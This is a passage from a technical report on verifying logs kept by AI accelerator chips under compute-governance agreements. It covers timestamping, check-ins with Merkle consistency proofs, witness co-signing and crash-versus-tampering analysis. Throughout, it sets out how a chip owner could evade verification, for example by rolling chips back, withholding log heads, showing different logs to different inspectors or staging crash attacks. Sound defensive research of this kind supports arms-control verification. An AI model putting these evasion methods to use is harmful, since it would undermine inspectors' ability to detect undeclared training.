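The host then sends the signed head (h₄, 4) to a timestamping authority, which issues a token at 12:01:30. If both times are accurate to within one second, the chip made the entry after 11:57:59 and before 12:01:31. The interval is 3 minutes and 32 seconds long and does not depend on the chip's clock.

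The hash chain extends these dates to other entries. Entry 5 must be later than the random value in entry 4, and a token for the final head sets the latest possible date for all six entries. If the log contained only a random value from 10:58 in entry 3 and one token from 14:02 for the final head, a verifier would still know that the chip wrote entries 4 and 5 between those times.

A prover that controls the network can widen the interval, but it cannot make the interval exclude the time the entry was made unless it knows R in advance or corrupts the authority. Feeding the chip an old random value makes the earliest possible date earlier, and delaying the request for a token makes the latest possible date later. The verifier can therefore set a maximum width and investigate any entry whose interval exceeds it.

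The dates show when the chip added the entry to the chain, which may not be when it copied the weights. Haber and Stornetta note that if time can pass between making a document and stamping it, the stamp shows only that nobody has backdated the document. They suggest making the stamp part of the event. In their example, a telephone switch would need linking data from the previous call before it could process the next. For an accelerator, the firmware could wait for a new random value, then freeze the chip, hash the memory and add the entry in one uninterrupted step.

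### Entries that never get a timestamp

A timestamping authority has no information about entries that nobody submits. If the prover sends it the head after entry 3 and nothing more, the token is valid and the authority has no reason to expect another request.

Haber and Stornetta argue that routine timestamping protects even documents whose date does not matter. A company that stamps all its documents every day cannot later alter the incriminating ones, because they were stamped before it discovered which they were. This works well against a cover-up that begins after the event, but a prover that plans an undeclared training run knows in advance which entries will be incriminating and can keep them from reaching the timestamping authority.

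The prover can also hold a head back while it decides whether to replace the log. Suppose it keeps the head (h₆, 6) until 17:00. If it expects an inspection, it may try to roll the chip back and produce a harmless version of the log. If not, it sends the original head for stamping. The token correctly shows that the head existed before 17:00, but a verifier cannot tell whether the entries are five hours or five minutes old unless they contain a random value. If they do, the wide interval between the issue of that value and the timestamp reveals the delay, although the prover may have an excuse for it.

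It might even get timestamps for both versions. Adams and colleagues require the authority to ignore what the hash represents and to leave the requester's identity out of the token. These rules protect customers' privacy, but they also keep the authority from noticing two different fifth entries from the same chip. To catch a fork, the authority would have to keep one list per chip and refuse any head that did not extend the last one.

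Late submission is a smaller problem when the owner benefits from submitting early. Petrie and Aarne discuss a rule that halts any training run after 10²⁶ operations. A developer could get around it by saving the unfinished model and loading it as the starting point of a "new" run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the hardware accept outside data only if an auditor or a public blockchain had recorded its hash months earlier. They estimate that with a three-month wait at each restart, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take about two and a half years. Submitting the hash late would only make the developer wait longer.

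### Clocks under the owner's control

Petrie and Aarne list a reliable real-time clock among the requirements for a processor that monitors an accelerator. This is difficult to provide because the owner controls the electricity, the circuit board and every message from outside. Ordinary inaccuracy would hardly matter for hourly entries, since a quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million drifts less than two seconds a day, or about ten minutes a year.

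A clock without a battery stops when the owner cuts the power. After power returns, the chip can count the seconds since it restarted but has no record of the current date. If the example chip was off from 11:30 to 13:30, it cannot determine on its own whether two hours or two days have passed. A prover that can also reset the date can hide a rollback better by giving the replacement entries the same times as the originals.

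To recover the date, the chip can send a nonce to a time server, which signs the nonce together with the current time, S. If the chip counts d seconds between sending the nonce and receiving the reply, the true time on arrival is between S and S + d, give or take the server's own error. Delaying the reply increases d, and Adams and colleagues advise treating any reply that takes too long as suspect. If the owner cuts the power during the wait to stop the chip from counting, the chip loses its nonce and will reject the reply.

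The owner could still hide a delay by slowing the chip's clock while the chip waits. Petrie notes that AI chips probably have several hardware clocks, and that comparing them might reveal tampering. Once the chip has the date, it can timestamp its own entries until it next loses power. The IETF describes a similar combination, in which one nonce exchange measures the difference between two clocks and ordinary timestamps are used after that.

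The time server may also give a false time. Roughtime, a protocol that Google introduced in 2016, uses several servers to detect this. The chip sends a nonce to server A, which signs it with the time and a margin of error. The chip then hashes A's reply together with a new random number and sends the result to server B as its nonce, so B must have signed after A.

Suppose server A gives the time as 14:00:00 and server B, which signs second, gives 13:20:00, each with a margin of ten seconds. B's time is 40 minutes earlier than A's, so at least one of them is wrong, and anyone can verify this from the two signed replies. The replies do not show which one is wrong, but if server C then gives 14:00:03, it is probably B. If B had given 15:00:00 instead, its reply would have been consistent with A's, because an hour might have passed between them, and the contradiction would have appeared only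 with C's reply. Clients are therefore meant to go through their list of servers twice, so that a false time in either direction conflicts with a later reply.

Roughtime can also set an earliest and a latest time for an entry. If the chip derives its nonce from its latest signed head, the server's reply timestamps that head. If the chip includes the reply in its next entry, that entry must be later than the reply. However, the protocol does not stop a prover from delaying every server's reply by the same amount, so the chip still needs a limit on waiting time. The prover could also block the servers it does not control, so the firmware would have to require replies from servers in several countries, which is impossible in a data center with no outside connection.

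A verifier that trusts neither the chip nor its host can rely on its own clock. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that the H100 has no built-in protected logging and that someone who controls the host can reset or forge its activity counters. In their test, the verifier sends the GPU a calculation that includes a fresh random value, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The verifier checks the answer and times it, and the GPU passes if its average time over many rounds is below a threshold. Slow answers suggest that the GPU is busy with other work or that another machine is doing the calculation. Monfared and colleagues present these measurements as indications of use, not proof. The tests also use computing time and power, and they can't show what the chip did before the test.

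### Timing the hashes on arrival

In Cankaya's design for MIRI, the network taps send hashes without timestamps, and the prover and the verifier each note when a hash arrives.

Cankaya's reason is that the last digits of a timestamp could carry secrets out of the data center. The prover can check the hashes by recomputing them, but it could not check a timestamp that way. If a tap reported times to the nanosecond and the prover could verify them only to the microsecond, the last three digits could have any value. A compromised tap could hide almost ten bits in each timestamp, so 26 timestamps could leak a 256-bit encryption key.

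Timing on arrival also means neither side has to trust the tap's clock, which the other side might have built or tampered with. Each party has its own record, and resolving a dispute about timing would mean comparing two clocks, each of which its owner can test.

The time when a hash leaves the data center could also carry hidden information. Cankaya therefore routes the hashes through the prover's equipment, which can send them on in batches or after random delays. An optical splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which can confirm that the prover has not changed the hashes. The delays make the arrival times less precise. If the equipment sent one batch a second, a hash could arrive up to a second late, which is precise enough to establish which hour's traffic it represents. It would be too imprecise for Cankaya's optional memory tests, which try to distinguish data in a server's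 own memory from data in another machine by a timing difference of only one or two microseconds. Those tests would need a precise clock close to the server.

An arrival time, like a timestamp, shows only that a hash existed by then, and the prover's equipment could have held the hash back. But the taps run continuously, so a delay longer than the agreed batching time would interrupt the stream, and the verifier would notice immediately. With snapshots as infrequent as Shavit's, a withheld entry would look like an ordinary gap.

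## Periodic check-ins with an inspector

A chip that its owner has rolled back can still sign a new nonce, so a fresh signature does not prove that the log is complete. The verifier also has to compare each log head with the last one it received from the same chip. Regular check-ins give the verifier its own record of heads for this comparison. The record works like a monotonic counter that the prover cannot alter, and unlike a counter built from fuses, it has no fixed limit on the number of updates.

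### The protocol

At 14:05 the inspector received the signed message (N, h₆, 6, 6) from the example chip, containing the nonce, the latest hash, the entry count and the hardware counter. Suppose the chip makes two more entries, at 15:00 and 16:00, and the inspector checks in again at 16:05 with a new nonce, N₂. The chip returns (N₂, h₈, 8, 8). The inspector's computer checks the reply as it did at 14:05 and then takes three further steps:

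1. It confirms that neither the entry count nor the counter has fallen since 14:05.
2. It gets entries 7 and 8 from the prover, adds them to the chain, starting from the h₆ in its own file, and confirms that the result is h₈.
3. It files the new head beside the old one.

Suppose that at 14:30 the prover got past the hardware counter, restored the chip to its 11:00 state and had it write replacement entries 4′ to 8′. The new head would have a count of 8 and a valid signature, but step 2 would fail because no entries 7 and 8 lead from h₆ to the new hash. Because run B is in the first six entries, the prover can no longer remove it unnoticed.

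### Merkle trees and consistency proofs

In step 2 the prover must hand over every new entry. This is easy with Shavit's snapshots, since a chip adds about three a month. A chip that recorded ten kernels a second would add 864,000 entries a day, or roughly 860 megabytes at a kilobyte each.

In 2009, Crosby and Wallach proposed a much shorter check using a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one remains, as Bayer and colleagues did for their daily timestamps. They found that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes of data to prove that one event belongs to a log of 80 million, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, has used such trees since 2013. Anyone can ask the operator of one of these logs to prove that today's version extends yesterday's.

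For the example log, let e₁ to e₈ be the hashes of the eight entries.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single entries | e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄, e₅, e₆, e₇, e₈ |
| Pairs | e₁₋₂ = H(e₁, e₂), and likewise e₃₋₄, e₅₋₆ and e₇₋₈ |
| Groups of four | e₁₋₄ = H(e₁₋₂, e₃₋₄) and e₅₋₈ = H(e₅₋₆, e₇₋₈) |
| Root of the eight-entry log | root₈ = H(e₁₋₄, e₅₋₈) |

At 14:05 the log had only six entries, so the pair e₅₋₆ joined the group of four directly:

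root₆ = H(e₁₋₄, e₅₋₆)

The chip signs the root and the entry count in place of the last chained hash. At 16:05 the inspector holds root₆ from the earlier check-in and receives root₈. The prover then sends a consistency proof of three hashes, e₁₋₄, e₅₋₆ and e₇₋₈, and the inspector makes two calculations:

H(e₁₋₄, e₅₋₆) must equal root₆

H(e₁₋₄, H(e₅₋₆, e₇₋₈)) must equal root₈

If both results match, the eight-entry log begins with the same six entries as before. If the prover had replaced entries 4 and 5, the original values of e₁₋₄ and e₅₋₆ would give only root₆, and the altered values would give only the new root. To pass both tests with one set of values, the prover would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

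The proof grows very slowly as the log gets longer. A chip that logged ten kernels a second for a year would have about 315 million entries. A proof that its log extends any earlier version would need at most about 30 hashes, just under a kilobyte.

The inspector can also ask about a single entry. To show that entry 4 is in the log, the prover hands over the entry with e₃, e₁₋₂ and e₅₋₈. The inspector can then compute root₈ from these without seeing the rest of the log.

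### What a prover can hide between check-ins

After 16:05 the prover can no longer change the first eight entries, but it might still remove later ones by returning the chip to its 16:05 state before the next check-in. A hardware counter that increments with every entry would prevent this, but a fuse counter that increments only once a month to save fuses would not.

Shavit uses 10¹⁵ operations per second as the speed of an H100. At that speed, 10,000 chips do this much work in a day:

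10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ operations

In 30 days they do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Shavit also lists the computing used to train several well-known models, which can be compared with these amounts.

| Time between check-ins | Most work hidden in one interval | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10²² | About a ninth of GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.5 times Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) |
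| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | Ten times PaLM (Google, 2022) |

These are upper limits, because real training runs use only part of a chip's full speed.

Even with daily check-ins, a prover can train a model with more than the 1.5 Chinchillas the table gives for one interval, because a rollback erases the log's record of a training run but not the model. The prover can save the weights on its own disks, roll the chips back just before the check-in, and load the weights again afterwards. After 30 daily intervals, it has done the same 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations as after one interval of 30 days.

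Shorter intervals between check-ins make rollback more laborious. If rolling a chip back and reloading the model took 20 minutes, the prover would lose 1.4% of its time with daily check-ins and a third of it with hourly ones. Each rollback is also another chance to make a mistake that the verifier notices.

Snapshots are rare in Shavit's scheme, so on most days the prover would have nothing to remove from most chips' logs. In a fleet of 10,000, only about 950 chips would make an entry on a given day. The prover would know which ones, because each chip sends a copy of its weights to the host at every snapshot. Over 30 days, the prover would need about 28,500 rollbacks with daily check-ins and 9,500 with a single check-in at the end. Daily check-ins would therefore only triple the prover's work.

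### Surprise timing, idle entries and chip-hours

If the prover doesn't know when the next check-in will come, it has to remove each incriminating entry quickly. Suppose removal takes ten minutes, and each chip gets one surprise check-in a day on average, timed independently of the others. Any one entry then has only a 0.7% chance of being in the log during a check-in. But if 1,000 chips were working on an undeclared run and each wrote one incriminating entry a day, the inspector would catch about seven entries a day on average, and the chance of catching none in a day would be 0.1%.

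A surprise check-in works only with a short deadline. The nonce reaches the prover's host before it reaches the chip, so the prover could delay it, roll the chip back and then pass the nonce on. Shavit noticed a similar problem with snapshots triggered by a central server, since the prover could swap the weights before forwarding the signal. If a rollback takes ten minutes, a ten-second deadline leaves no time for it. The prover could still fail to answer and blame the network, so the verifier also needs a rule for missed check-ins.

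Regular entries make a rollback harder to hide. If the firmware writes an entry every hour, even when the chip is idle, the verifier expects 24 entries a day from every running chip, and a prover that removes a day's entries has to replace them. A public random value in each entry would not prevent quick replacement, because the prover could save the day's 24 values and feed them to the chip one after another. The firmware should therefore also count a full hour on its own clock before it writes the next entry. Replacing a day's entries would then take a day, so the log would still be a day behind at the check-in unless the prover could speed up the chip's clock.

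The verifier can also require the prover to account for every chip-hour, as in the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe. Over 30 days, 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours, and the prover would have to assign each to declared work, idleness or time switched off. The verifier could not allow many unexplained hours, because even one per chip per day would be 4% of the total, enough for 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or almost twice the compute used to train Chinchilla.

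The verifier can also count the random snapshots, which should arrive at a known average rate. If all 10,000 chips run for 30 days, it should receive about 30,000 snapshots, with a standard deviation of about 173. A shortfall of 600, or 2%, would occur by chance less than once in a thousand months. A prover that deleted snapshots to hide more than about 2% of the fleet's running time would probably fail this test, even if each chip's log looked normal. But 2% of the fleet's work over those 30 days is 5.2 × 10²³ operations, slightly less than was used to train Chinchilla. A prover could also explain the missing snapshots by claiming that some chips had been off.

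Claims that chips were off or idle need evidence from outside the log. Kimpson's measurements of a GPU's supply current could provide it. Cankaya describes another option, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. Memory full of the verifier's data has no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives hours. The verifier also has to rule out that the machine is fetching the answers from another machine nearby.

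### Waiting for an acknowledgement

Shavit's central server closes the gap between check-ins more directly, because the chip freezes after each snapshot until the server acknowledges the hash. In the example, the server would hold w₄ before run B could take another step. A later rollback would not remove it from the server, and if the prover blocked the message, the chip would stay frozen.

The acknowledgement has to include the hash and the entry number, both covered by the server's signature. Otherwise the prover could save an old acknowledgement and reuse it to release the chip without sending anything.

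The prover might still cut the power during the freeze, before the hash leaves the building, and then restore the chip's state from before the snapshot, so that the server never receives a record of the entry. To prevent repeated silent restarts, the firmware could require the server's permission to start work after every loss of power. A prover that cut the power at every snapshot from an undeclared run would then leave a record of about 1,000 restarts a day across the fleet, and its snapshot total would be too low.

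An acknowledgement every ten days takes up almost none of a single chip's time, but chips in a large training run work in step. With 10,000 chips in one run, some chip would take a snapshot every 86 seconds on average. If each exchange with the server took a fifth of a second and held up the whole run, the run would lose about 200 seconds a day, or 0.2% of its time.

A prover would probably worry more about giving a foreign government the power to stop its chips. If the server went down, a run of this size would typically stall within a couple of minutes. The firmware could allow a grace period, but that would again leave an interval unreported. With an hour's grace, the prover could delete the records of up to 3.6 × 10²² operations each time it could arrange an outage. It would be better to use several servers in different countries and let the chip resume when enough of them have replied.

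### Different logs for different inspectors

Comparing each head with the last one does not expose a fork, in which the prover shows two verifiers different logs. If a domestic regulator and a foreign inspectorate both check in with the example chip, a prover that can roll the chip back could keep a saved state for each and load the right one before each check-in. The regulator, which may have approved run B, would see a log that includes it, while the inspectorate would see a log that omits it. Each log would correctly extend the versions its verifier had already seen.

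The two verifiers can expose the fork by exchanging heads, even if the heads cover different numbers of entries. If the regulator has root₆ and the inspectorate has root₈, they can ask the prover for a consistency proof between the two. The prover can't produce one if the roots come from different branches. A head reveals nothing about the entries except how many there are, so even unfriendly governments could exchange heads.

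However, the parties have to actually compare heads. The original Certificate Transparency standard called for its users to exchange them but left the method to a later document. Governments in an agreement could make the comparison automatic by appointing witnesses. A witness keeps the latest head from each chip and co-signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. An inspector then accepts only heads with enough co-signatures.

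If each head needed signatures from four of five witnesses, two conflicting heads would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. A fork would therefore succeed only if at least three witnesses were dishonest or compromised. One witness could be offline without stopping the system. The witnesses could also serve as Shavit's servers, with the chip resuming work once four had signed. No single government could then stop the chips or hide a fork, but the prover and its close allies should run no more than two of the five witnesses.

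### Commitments that never arrive

A prover that cannot alter a message may still discard it. In Cankaya's network-tap design, the verifier's on-site device can detect any change the prover's equipment makes to the hashes, but it cannot detect whether hashes are lost farther along the line.

Cankaya tentatively suggests a signed summary as a defense. It would be the root of a "Merkle mountain range", a row of complete Merkle trees of different sizes. After six hashes, the row has one tree of four and one of two, with e₁₋₄ and e₅₋₆ at their peaks. The seventh hash forms its own tree. The eighth pairs with it, and the trees merge into a single tree of eight. Hashing the peaks together gives a root that covers every hash sent so far.

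This suits a simple device, because a tap has to store only the peaks and the count. Even after a trillion hashes, it would store at most 40 peaks, which take up 1,280 bytes.

Suppose the tap sends six hashes and then a signed root with the count 6, and the prover drops the fourth and fifth hashes. The verifier has four hashes and a root that covers six, so it knows two are missing and can demand them from the prover. Only the original two will give the right root. If the prover drops the root as well, the next root will still cover the missing hashes. The prover would have to block every later root, and the verifier would notice this if the taps send roots on a fixed schedule.

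Signing would complicate the taps, which Cankaya wants to keep as simple as possible. It would also create a new way to leak secrets. The prover can recompute every hash to confirm that the tap has added nothing, but it can't recompute a signature without the tap's private key. Many signature schemes allow more than one valid signature for a message, so a compromised tap could hide information in its choice among them. The taps would need a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message.

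### Data centers with no outside connection

Some of the chips that matter most to a verifier may be in air-gapped data centers, which have no connection to outside networks. If the prover could roll back the permanent memory where these chips store their hashes, it could leave their work between an inspector's visits unreported. With a visit every 90 days, 10,000 chips could do up to 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations between visits.

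A site like this can still report on all its logs in a short message. Once a day, the prover could collect a signed head from each of the 10,000 chips and combine them in a Merkle tree. The root is 32 bytes, or 64 hexadecimal characters, so an official could read it over the telephone. At the next visit, the inspector would ask for the heads behind each day's root and check that every chip's log passes through them. The prover would have to choose each day's version of the logs that day, without knowing what the inspector would later ask about. The longest unreported interval would fall from 90 days to one. The prover could still remove entries within each day, so the chips would also need a counter or entries at regular intervals.

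Another option is to put the verifier's server in or near the prover's facility, a possibility Cankaya calls a "verifier-proxy". A chip could then wait for an acknowledgement without any outside connection, and the inspector would collect the server's records at each visit. The server would stay at the prover's site between visits, so both sides would have to guard it.

### Secrets, sabotage and the load of a large fleet

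Check-ins can reveal a little about a prover's work. A verifier can tell how busy a chip was from the number of kernels it logged, though firmware can hide this by writing summary entries at a fixed rate. A hash can also reveal a short or predictable entry. If an idle chip's entry contains only the word "idle" and the time, anyone with its hash can guess the content and confirm the guess. The prover can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing, and can disclose the number later if an inspector asks about the entry.

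Cankaya identifies a subtler leak, in which a device built by the verifier could convey one bit of information by deliberately causing a fault. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

Chip owners also fear sabotage. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects to a US plan for location checks because attackers might use the mechanism to locate chips in sensitive systems or to disable them. This objection is much stronger against firmware that stops the chip while waiting for an acknowledgement than against firmware that only signs a head on request, which needs no command for stopping the chip. A prover would reasonably ask for several independent servers before accepting firmware that waits for an acknowledgement.

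Check-ins would produce little data. If 100,000 chips checked in once a day and each sent about a kilobyte, the verifier would receive slightly more than one message a second and about 100 megabytes a day. A world stock of ten million chips, the figure Shavit uses for one estimate, would send about 116 messages a second, which one ordinary server could handle. The full logs can stay with the prover until the verifier asks for particular entries. Cankaya aims to keep the cost of the whole verification system, of which check-ins would be a small part, below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware and ideally below 1%.

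People would have more trouble than computers keeping up with the check-ins. If one check-in in 10,000 failed for an innocent reason, a fleet of 100,000 chips, each checking in once a day, would produce ten false alarms a day, and someone would have to explain each one.

### Check-ins that exist or are planned in late 2026

The remote check-ins now in use or before the US Congress are meant to monitor the health of AI chips and to stop smuggling. They record a chip's location and condition, but not which models it has trained.

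The largest is Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA announced in December 2025 as an optional service for data centers. NVIDIA said at the time that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The customer installs a program on the host computer, and the program sends measurements of power, temperature, utilization and errors to NVIDIA's cloud service. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, citing Reuters, reports that the software can also estimate a GPU's location from the time messages take to reach NVIDIA's servers.

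The service includes something close to the first half of a log check-in. According to NVIDIA, the GPU measures its configuration once a day or on demand and signs the measurements with a key that traces back to NVIDIA. An NVIDIA server compares the measurements with the expected values and returns pass or fail. This works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

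Passing a check shows that the chip is genuine and has an approved configuration at that moment, but gives no history. The utilization figures do build up a history, but Monfared and colleagues warn that the owner could forge them, because a program on the owner's computer collects them. NVIDIA does not describe a hash-chained log or a record of which workloads ran.

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. The service is meant to help them prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

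The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, would have required location verification on covered chips within 180 days. A June 2026 amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would allow a year and more broadly require a mechanism that can reliably show whether an exported chip has gone to a prohibited destination. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the act was in the House's final version of the annual defense bill on December 9, and Congress was on track to pass it within days.

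The act may not lead to remote check-ins. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply: inspections of the facility, statements by the company, or signals from the chip. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes the strictest option as one in which a GPU would signal its location when it comes online. A chip that ran for months without a restart might then send only one signal during that time.

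The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. Foster said that nothing was in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions.

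According to PolicyRisk's summary of the House bill, the Commerce Department could also keep a record of each covered chip's location and end user. A verifier could use that record to work out how many logs to expect, though it would not contain workloads.

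## Telling an attack from a crash, a repair or a lost connection

When a chip's log and counter disagree, or the chip doesn't reply to a check-in, an inspector still has to find out why. Large data centers have hardware failures every day, and many leave the same traces as an attack.

### A power cut between two writes

The firmware cannot save a new state and raise the hardware counter at the same time, so the power may fail between the two steps. Suppose this happens at noon, while the example chip is adding entry 4, the first entry that contains evidence of run B.

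| Moment | If the counter rises first | If the firmware saves first |
|---|---|---|
| Just before noon | Counter 3, saved state 3 | Counter 3, saved state 3 |
| First step | Counter rises to 4 | Firmware saves state 4 |
| Power fails | Counter 4, saved state 3 | Counter 3, saved state 4 |
| Restart | State 3 looks outdated, as after a rollback | State 4 looks unfinished, and an old copy of state 3 still matches the counter |
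| Risk | An honest chip stops working | The prover can choose which state to keep |

*Memoir*, by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, explains that if the counter rises first, it stays ahead of every state the computer can supply, so the protected program never runs again. Brandenburger and colleagues add that the program may wrongly report a rollback when the server is honest.

Saving the state before raising the counter, as in the earlier counter protocol, keeps an honest chip working but lets the prover delete an entry. The prover can tell from the host's copy of the weights that entry 4 will contain run B. It can then remove entry 4 by cutting the power before the counter rises and restoring state 3. Parno and colleagues found a similar weakness in two-phase commit, a database method in which a program prepares a change and makes it final later. An attacker who learns something about the result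 between these steps can abandon the changes it dislikes.

The prover could also crash the chip repeatedly and collect several versions of state 4. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* prevents this with a rule from *Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) that raises the counter by two after any crash. In the example, the counter would go from 3 to 5, which makes every leftover version of state 4 useless. But the prover can still discard the one entry that was unfinished when the power failed.

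Memoir removes that choice as well, because after a crash the hash in its protected memory lets the program repeat only the same request, which gives the same result. An accelerator cannot repeat a snapshot after a power cut, because its memory loses the weights, but it could at least record that the snapshot had begun. The system in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* writes an intent record before each change and a completion record after it. Similarly, a chip could raise its counter once before freezing and again after saving the entry, so that a crash in between would show up as an unfinished snapshot. At one snapshot every ten days, the extra increment would halve the life of a 100-fuse counter from 1,000 days to 500.

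A crash can erase more data when a system groups its updates. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) updates an outside counter once per "epoch", and a crash can return the stored data to the last completed epoch. Its epochs last between 1 and 281 milliseconds. If the counter were a fuse counter raised monthly, each epoch would last a month.

### Crash attacks on logs

In a crash attack, the attacker deletes the latest log entries and then crashes the machine. Blass and Noubir (2017), in *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance*, pointed out that the result looks the same as a real power failure. Truncation-resistant signatures do not distinguish the two, because a real failure can also destroy the key or signature that marks the end of the log.

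The logging system SLiC encrypts each entry and writes it to an unpredictable place in the file, so an intruder cannot tell which entries are the latest and can only delete at random. The verifier can work out where each entry belongs. If only the last entries are missing, the cause was probably a crash, while gaps throughout the log indicate an attack.

SLiC fails against an attacker who can watch the log file grow, as an accelerator's owner can. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) shows that such an attacker can restore an earlier copy of the file, delete the keys and blame an ordinary crash. It concludes that nobody can distinguish this attack from an ordinary crash unless some trustworthy key information survives.

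A verifier can still limit which damage it attributes to a crash. Avizheh and colleagues define *cs* as the largest number of entries that a normal crash can destroy. If a log ends at entry n, the verifier accepts damaged or missing entries only from n − cs + 1 to n + cs. With cs = 2 and a log that ends at entry 100, a crash could explain problems with entries 99 to 102, but a missing entry 90 would indicate tampering. Chu and colleagues apply the same principle to whole disks by defining which contents a genuine crash can leave behind, and Rollbaccine restores a disk only to one of those states.

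An accelerator that stays frozen until it has saved its entry could have a cs as low as one. Setting cs is harder for a host computer that queues entries. An attacker could keep the host busy to lengthen the delay that Hoang and colleagues describe, which would make a larger loss look plausible.

Avizheh and colleagues also propose using two keys. One changes with every entry and the other at random, on average once every m entries. After a crash, the verifier checks whether the second key on the device fits the length of the log. If the attacker leaves that key alone and removes ℓ entries more than a crash could explain, the chance of success is at most

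(1 − 1/m)^ℓ × 1 / (⌊cs/m⌋ + 1)

With m = 10 and cs = 1, an attacker who removes 50 extra entries has a 0.5% chance of success, but one who removes three has a 73% chance. A chip with Shavit's snapshots makes only about three entries a month, so the method would give it little protection with these settings.

*Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019) describes a different scheme, which recovers lost entries by mixing each entry into about five cells of a table. For a log of n entries, the table can restore up to √n lost ones, or 100 out of 10,000, and takes up only 12% more space than the entries alone. A prover that holds the whole table can destroy more entries than the table can restore, so at least part of the table would have to be stored elsewhere.

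### Restored backups and replaced boards

Operators also restore systems to earlier states for legitimate reasons, such as to undo a faulty software update. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* presents REBOUND, a system that permits this but records each restored state as a new version. If the prover restores a backup of version 3 when the latest version is 6, REBOUND creates a version 7 with the same contents as version 3 and records who asked for it, why, and which version it came from. Versions 4 to 6 stay in the history.

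Administrators can also ban a version, such as one with a security flaw. REBOUND ties the list of bans to the same counter as the data, so an attacker cannot bring back a banned version by supplying an old list. An update takes 0.4 to 1 second per object, which would be acceptable for occasional repairs.

REBOUND enforces rules about who may approve a rollback, but leaves others to set those rules. In an AI agreement, the prover's own administrators would approve any rollback the prover wanted, though REBOUND would stop them from hiding it. A simple rule for accelerators would let the prover restore models, data and software freely, but never an earlier state of the log. The log would record each restoration as a new entry.

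Replacing a board is harder because the counter belongs to the old hardware. Brandenburger and colleagues explain that an administrator must read the last value from the old machine and set it on the new one, which is impossible if the old machine no longer responds. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to move a running protected program and its counters to another machine while ensuring that only one copy runs. The method requires a trusted party only to enroll the machines at the start, but the old machine must still be working to hand over its state.

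An accelerator's log could end when the chip is replaced. The verifier would record the old chip's final head, register the new chip's key and note which chip it replaced. If the old chip had died, the verifier's last head would be from the latest check-in, and the prover might be unable to produce any later entries. With daily check-ins, a prover that falsely claimed a chip had died could therefore erase up to a day of its record. Moving a job between working chips doesn't create this problem, because each chip keeps its own log of its part of the work.

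Such claims would be common. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If those rates applied per server, a fleet of 12,500 eight-chip servers (100,000 chips) would have 250 to 625 failures a month.

### Lost connections

Network links fail often enough to cause many missed check-ins. In an example from *MCCL* (2026), each link between a server's network card and a switch lasts five years on average, but a job on 100,000 GPUs would still have its first failure within half an hour. At that rate, about 55 links would fail every day.

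A lost connection delays the delivery of a log head but does not delete entries. When the connection returns, the chip's log should continue from the last head in the verifier's file and contain every entry due in the meantime. If five hourly entries are missing, a lost connection does not explain the gap, and if the log also shows no restart, neither does a power cut.

The connection may also fail after the verifier's server has stored a hash but before its acknowledgment reaches the chip. The chip then sends entry 4 again, which looks like a replay. Brandenburger and colleagues handle a similar case by marking the second message as a retry, so the recipient repeats its earlier answer and raises no alarm. A log server could do the same if both messages contained the same hash. Two different hashes for entry 4 would reveal a fork.

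### How many failures 100,000 chips would produce

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports failure data from a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78% of them caused by hardware. For the 12,500 servers in the example fleet, this gives

12.5 × 2.3 ≈ 29 interruptions a day, or about 863 in 30 days

If each interruption restarted one server, about 6,900 chip logs would contain a break every month.

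Other clusters fail more often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs, or about 1,840 a month if scaled to 100,000 GPUs. *SIGMA* (2025) reports 5.52 disruptions a day on just over 1,600 newly deployed accelerators, or about 10,000 a month at the same scale. A verifier would therefore have to measure the normal failure rate at each site, and measure it again when new hardware arrived.

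Many failures leave no broken part to examine. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and the share was 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. At those rates, an inspector would have only computer records to examine for between 196 and 630 of the 863 monthly interruptions. If those records gave no cause for 1% of all interruptions, about nine a month would remain unexplained.

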